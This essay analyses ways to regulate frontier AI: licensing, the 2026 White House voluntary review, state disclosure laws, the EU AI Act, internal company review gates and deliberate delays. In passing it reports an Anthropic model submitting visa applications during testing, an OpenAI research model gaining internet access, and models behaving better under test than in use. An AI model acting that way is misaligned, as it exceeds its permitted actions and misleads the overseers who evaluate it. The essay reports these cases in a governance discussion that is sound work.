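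Carpenter and Ezell mainly object that frontier AI lacks much of what makes drug approval workable. A molecule stays the same after approval, but anyone with a model's weights can retrain it, and a company can give a model new abilities by connecting it to new tools. The regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product. Drug reviewers also know roughly what to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it will happen, while AI testers mostly look for dangers that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use.

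Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish follow-up studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies after five years. But they leave open the possibility of licensing frontier models. Training one takes so much computing power that the data center's owner could notice it, and a few large developers are easier to supervise than hundreds of small ones.

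Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, draws on that experience to oppose licensing AI in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). He writes that commercial radio licenses came to protect the businesses that held them more than the public. He also expects people to build "pirate AI" on free open models, which he compares to an unlicensed radio station his agency found in a Brooklyn attic. He would rather set standards for everyone's products and create a new agency to enforce them. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet the commission's limits on radio signals but could otherwise work however its maker liked.

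Wheeler is right that a license for the biggest developers would miss open models. Those trail the best closed models by some months, so licensing the leaders would gain about that much time, which is useful if somebody uses it to fix vulnerable software. Wheeler proposes standards instead. An engineer can measure a toy's radio signals before it goes on sale, but a standard for whether a model helps people build weapons would need the same immature tests as a license.

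### What courts would allow

A president probably can't create an AI licensing system without Congress. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance.

Free speech is a less certain obstacle. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an arms-export license to publish his encryption program. A federal district court agreed that the software was speech, but the case ended without a binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They expect courts to accept a licensing requirement for releasing models if it includes proper procedures. A law that classified AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government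 would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

For licenses that affect speech, courts have usually wanted a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. Requiring that speed makes thorough testing harder and could bring back the short deadlines that cause trouble when an office is overloaded.

Mark and Scher, who favor restricting dangerous models, consider slow agency procedure the largest obstacle to approval regulation. By the time an agency finishes a rule, the models it was written for may be obsolete. Congress could reduce this problem by putting the license requirement in the statute and letting the agency update the list of tests quickly. But Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes Congress as at an impasse, and President Trump opposes AI legislation.

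### Thirty days for the government

The administration chose voluntary review. In late May 2026, it abruptly postponed an order nearly identical to the one Trump signed on June 2, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The signed order gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

The agencies had to design a classified test of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models." The agencies also had to design a framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners." The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the public may get the model even later.

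This approach is quick, uses some of the government's best hackers, and needs no new law. But it leaves a lot out. For example, it would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

The White House order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Lawyers still disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary programs with many participants tend to become expected standards, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure. Because the test is classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies. The disclaimer also doesn't cover powers that come from other laws, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require a license for Anthropic's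 models.

### How the voluntary system has worked

The White House was soon pressing companies to join. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models by late June, and that officials wanted Meta to do the same. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed basic questions that were still open, including what counted as a frontier model.

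Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. But they would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, it was still unpublished on September 10. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read it by then, while open-source developers had largely been left out. This weakens the argument that voluntary review is preferable because licensing favors large companies.

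At the end of September the administration added a second voluntary arrangement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, accept outside audits, and have an independent board committee review their progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding," but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In a Cato Institute article, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a step toward self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

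In October Trump named a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force then told laboratories to report such incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

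The Joint Commitment had no dates until December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has now agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
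| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Four weeks is also a short time to choose an auditor carefully, and a company could meet the first deadline just by signing a contract. Still, the deadlines make it possible to catch a company breaking its word, which was hard in September.

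This is not licensing in practice, because a company may still legally release a model without taking part. But everyone involved knows that the same government can restrict that company's foreign users. An applicant for an ordinary license would get published criteria, a written decision and usually a right to appeal. A company in a secret voluntary program gets none of these, so it can feel much of the pressure of licensing with few of the protections. The public cannot judge the program until officials publish whether the reviews have found a dangerous flaw or delayed a release.

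### Reports, fines and auditors

Three states have passed laws that require developers to disclose information about their frontier models.

| Law | In effect | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million a year | Safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
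| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Large developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

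The main strength of these laws is that they exist and bind companies that would rather not take part. They also don't require officials to decide in advance which models are dangerous. Incident reports could show regulators what goes wrong in practice, knowledge that Carpenter and Ezell find missing when they compare AI with drugs.

However, none of the three laws gives an official the power to refuse. New York came closest. In June 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban. The fines are also small. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company above the revenue threshold.

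Audits could make the reports more reliable, but if auditors check only whether a company followed its own safety framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily. The auditors might also depend on the company for fees and access, as in the dispute over Delve's certificates. Illinois could improve on this by choosing the auditor from an approved list and letting auditors run their own tests.

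### Europe's postponed checks

The European Union's AI Act lists "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, grading exams and deciding who gets credit. It also covers AI in products that already need safety checks, including many medical devices. Before selling such a system, a company must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the act's requirements for data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. This is certification, which Carpenter and Ezell distinguish from approval regulation. For most of the listed uses, the company does the assessment itself.

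The EU AI Act covers both frontier models and ordinary systems that affect people's lives. Its rules concern the AI itself rather than a vehicle's brake pedals or a data center's fan noise. A company that sells to Europeans can't avoid the act by moving a data center.

The main objection is that the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, a delay of 16 months, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of a year (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). It did so partly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies were supposed to use. NHTSA had the same difficulty with Zoox's driving software.

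The postponement will have effects after 2027, because the act mostly exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties begin. A company that launches a hiring tool for private employers in November 2027 can keep selling it without an assessment until it significantly changes the design.

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk," and its developer has to test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't need approval to release the model, but the European Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, order the company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $300 million, or 300 times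 the maximum for a violation in California. For frontier models, these powers matter much more than the conformity assessments.

### Gates inside the company

A company can examine its models earlier and more closely than any government can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes in unusual detail how one company does this. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers. A model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI has introduced safety cases for these decisions, like those California's DMV requires for driverless cars.

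OpenAI also says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is fast for a company, but 1,000 agents each issuing one command a second could issue 35,000 more in that time. The 35 seconds also don't include the time it takes someone to notice the problem and give the order.

Some evidence suggests that pre-release tests can stop a model from being released. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

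The objection is that the people who run a checkpoint work for a company that loses money when the checkpoint holds up its work. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models for months before a breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The breach led to a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI. A company can also change its own rules quickly when it is under pressure from a competitor.

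Outside evaluators could help if they are independent enough. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to letting outsiders evaluate its models will create meaningful oversight. That probably depends on who picks the evaluators, how much access they get and whether they can publish a bad result without permission.

The law can also make a company's own checkpoints harder to waive. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and they can be fined for breaking them. But the risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise less in those frameworks.

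### Adding friction on purpose

A government or company could also slow down particular steps where a mistake would be costly, without reviewing everything.

Staged release is the most familiar example. Suppose a new model will have 100 million users and will seriously harm one in a million of them. Releasing it to everyone at once would harm about 100 people. If the company starts with 5% of users, it should expect about five cases. Even if only half of such cases are discovered, the company has a 92% chance of learning of at least one. Stopping the release at that point would spare about 95 people.

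This is Gans's argument for small experiments. It works for harms common enough to show up in a small group, but badly for a single attacker who needs the model only once. To guard against such an attacker, the company has to choose the first users carefully, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, instead of at random.

A waiting period should be tied to a named test, so that somebody learns something from it. In the earlier example (a system worth $100 million a year, with a 5% chance of a $10 billion loss), a one-month wait would cost about $8 million and be worthwhile if it had a 1.6% chance of revealing the danger. But a new frontier model might be worth $10 billion a year more than the one it replaces. A month's wait would then cost about $790 million. At the same 5% risk, a test with a 50% chance of finding the danger would justify that wait only if the possible loss exceeded about $32 billion.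 People who worry about an engineered pandemic will think that threshold is easily met, while those who expect ordinary bugs and fraud will not.

The law would also have to say what happens if the test is late. Automatic approval could let dangerous models through, while an open-ended wait would let the regulator block safe ones by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise would end the wait on a fixed date unless the regulator names a test that the model failed or evidence that the company has not supplied.

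The case for delay is stronger when an action can't be undone, because that is when waiting to learn more is most valuable. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. It would therefore make sense to require more testing before a company publishes a model's weights than before it sells access. Similarly, an AI agent could read files freely but need a person's approval to send money, delete a backup or, after Anthropic's incident, submit an official form.

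People get bored with approval requests, and Livermore's workers would be no protection if they clicked "approve" without thinking. A short delay with a chance to cancel may work better for routine actions. For example, a bank could hold an agent's payment for an hour and let the customer stop it. People would then have fewer decisions to make, so they would be more likely to think about each one.

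The Institute for Law & AI has proposed requiring congressional approval for major government uses of AI. The proposal responds to Peterson's worry that leaders could replace reluctant officials with compliant AI. A vote in Congress would restore some of the resistance lost with those officials and force the executive branch to explain publicly what the system is for.

Congress is slow and often deadlocked, so useful systems for paying benefits or finding fraud could wait years for approval. "Major" would therefore need a tight definition, perhaps covering systems that can order arrests, use force or cut off essential benefits without a human decision. It matters at least as much whether a system can go ahead if Congress doesn't vote. Under American law, large arms sales proceed unless Congress votes to stop them, and Congress has never blocked one that way. A similar rule for AI would mostly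 produce paperwork. Requiring Congress to vote in favor of each major system would be a real check, but it would also cause much more delay.

### Who would do the checking?

Licensing would need the most government staff. Smith says the regulator would need experts in machine learning, cybersecurity and computer engineering, its own computing power for experiments and, above all, speed. He considers giving the job to the Commerce Department, which already tests models and runs export controls, or the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and experience protecting nuclear secrets. A new agency could focus on AI alone but would have to build these capabilities from scratch.

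Carpenter and Ezell compare frontier AI with banking, where they count more than 60,000 government bank examiners. That figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and probably includes examiners who work for private firms. A licensing office for frontier models could be far smaller. If eight developers each submitted six models or major updates a year, and ten people spent a month on each, the 48 reviews would take about 10,000 working days, or about 46 full-time staff. Even if management, security and inspections quadrupled that number, the office would have fewer than 200 staff. The main difficulty would be hiring them, because AI companies want the same people and can pay them far more.

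The voluntary program can borrow specialists from the NSA, but they know more about hacking than about biology or how a model might deceive its developers. State offices need fewer people because they mainly receive reports, but they still need some who can tell when a report leaves out something important. California, New York and Illinois could save effort by sharing these specialists. Illinois will also depend on qualified auditors, and there are very few yet. Many people who could do this work have worked for the companies they would audit, or want to work for them.

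The European Union divides AI oversight among the Commission, national authorities and private assessment bodies. The Commission handles the largest general-purpose models, so the small size of its technical staff matters most for frontier AI. Inside a company, the independence of reviewers is a bigger problem than their number. They need enough time before a launch, and a way to reach the board if a product manager overrules them. Congress would also need technical advice, because it closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

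### Should the old permits stay in the meantime?

The right replacement depends on what the permit contributes now. California's driverless-car permits and Utah's medical reviews already produce information about AI and let officials stop it, so removing them before a better system works would be a clear loss. NHTSA's exemption process is a closer case because a brake-pedal rule is a poor reason to examine driving software, though it let the agency impose useful terms on Zoox. Even if NHTSA drops the pedal requirement, it could keep those terms for driverless cars until its new performance standards are ready.

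Zoning and environmental permits for data centers provide almost no information about the models inside, so the case for them should rest on what they do for neighbors, air and water.

If an old rule stays in force until a substitute works, the substitute may never arrive. Companies that already hold the old permit may be happy to keep competitors waiting, and an agency may prefer a procedure it knows. The opposite mistake is to repeal the old rule on a fixed date and hope the new one will be ready. Europe's standards bodies missed their deadline, and lawmakers then postponed the duties that depended on the standards.

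A legislature could avoid both problems by repealing the old check only if its substitute passes a test. For driverless cars, NHTSA might run its new standards alongside the exemption process for a year and check whether they catch the same software faults. If they do, the exemption process would end. If nobody has run the comparison by the end of the year, the agency would have to explain why to Congress and set a new date, and the old terms would stay in force until then.
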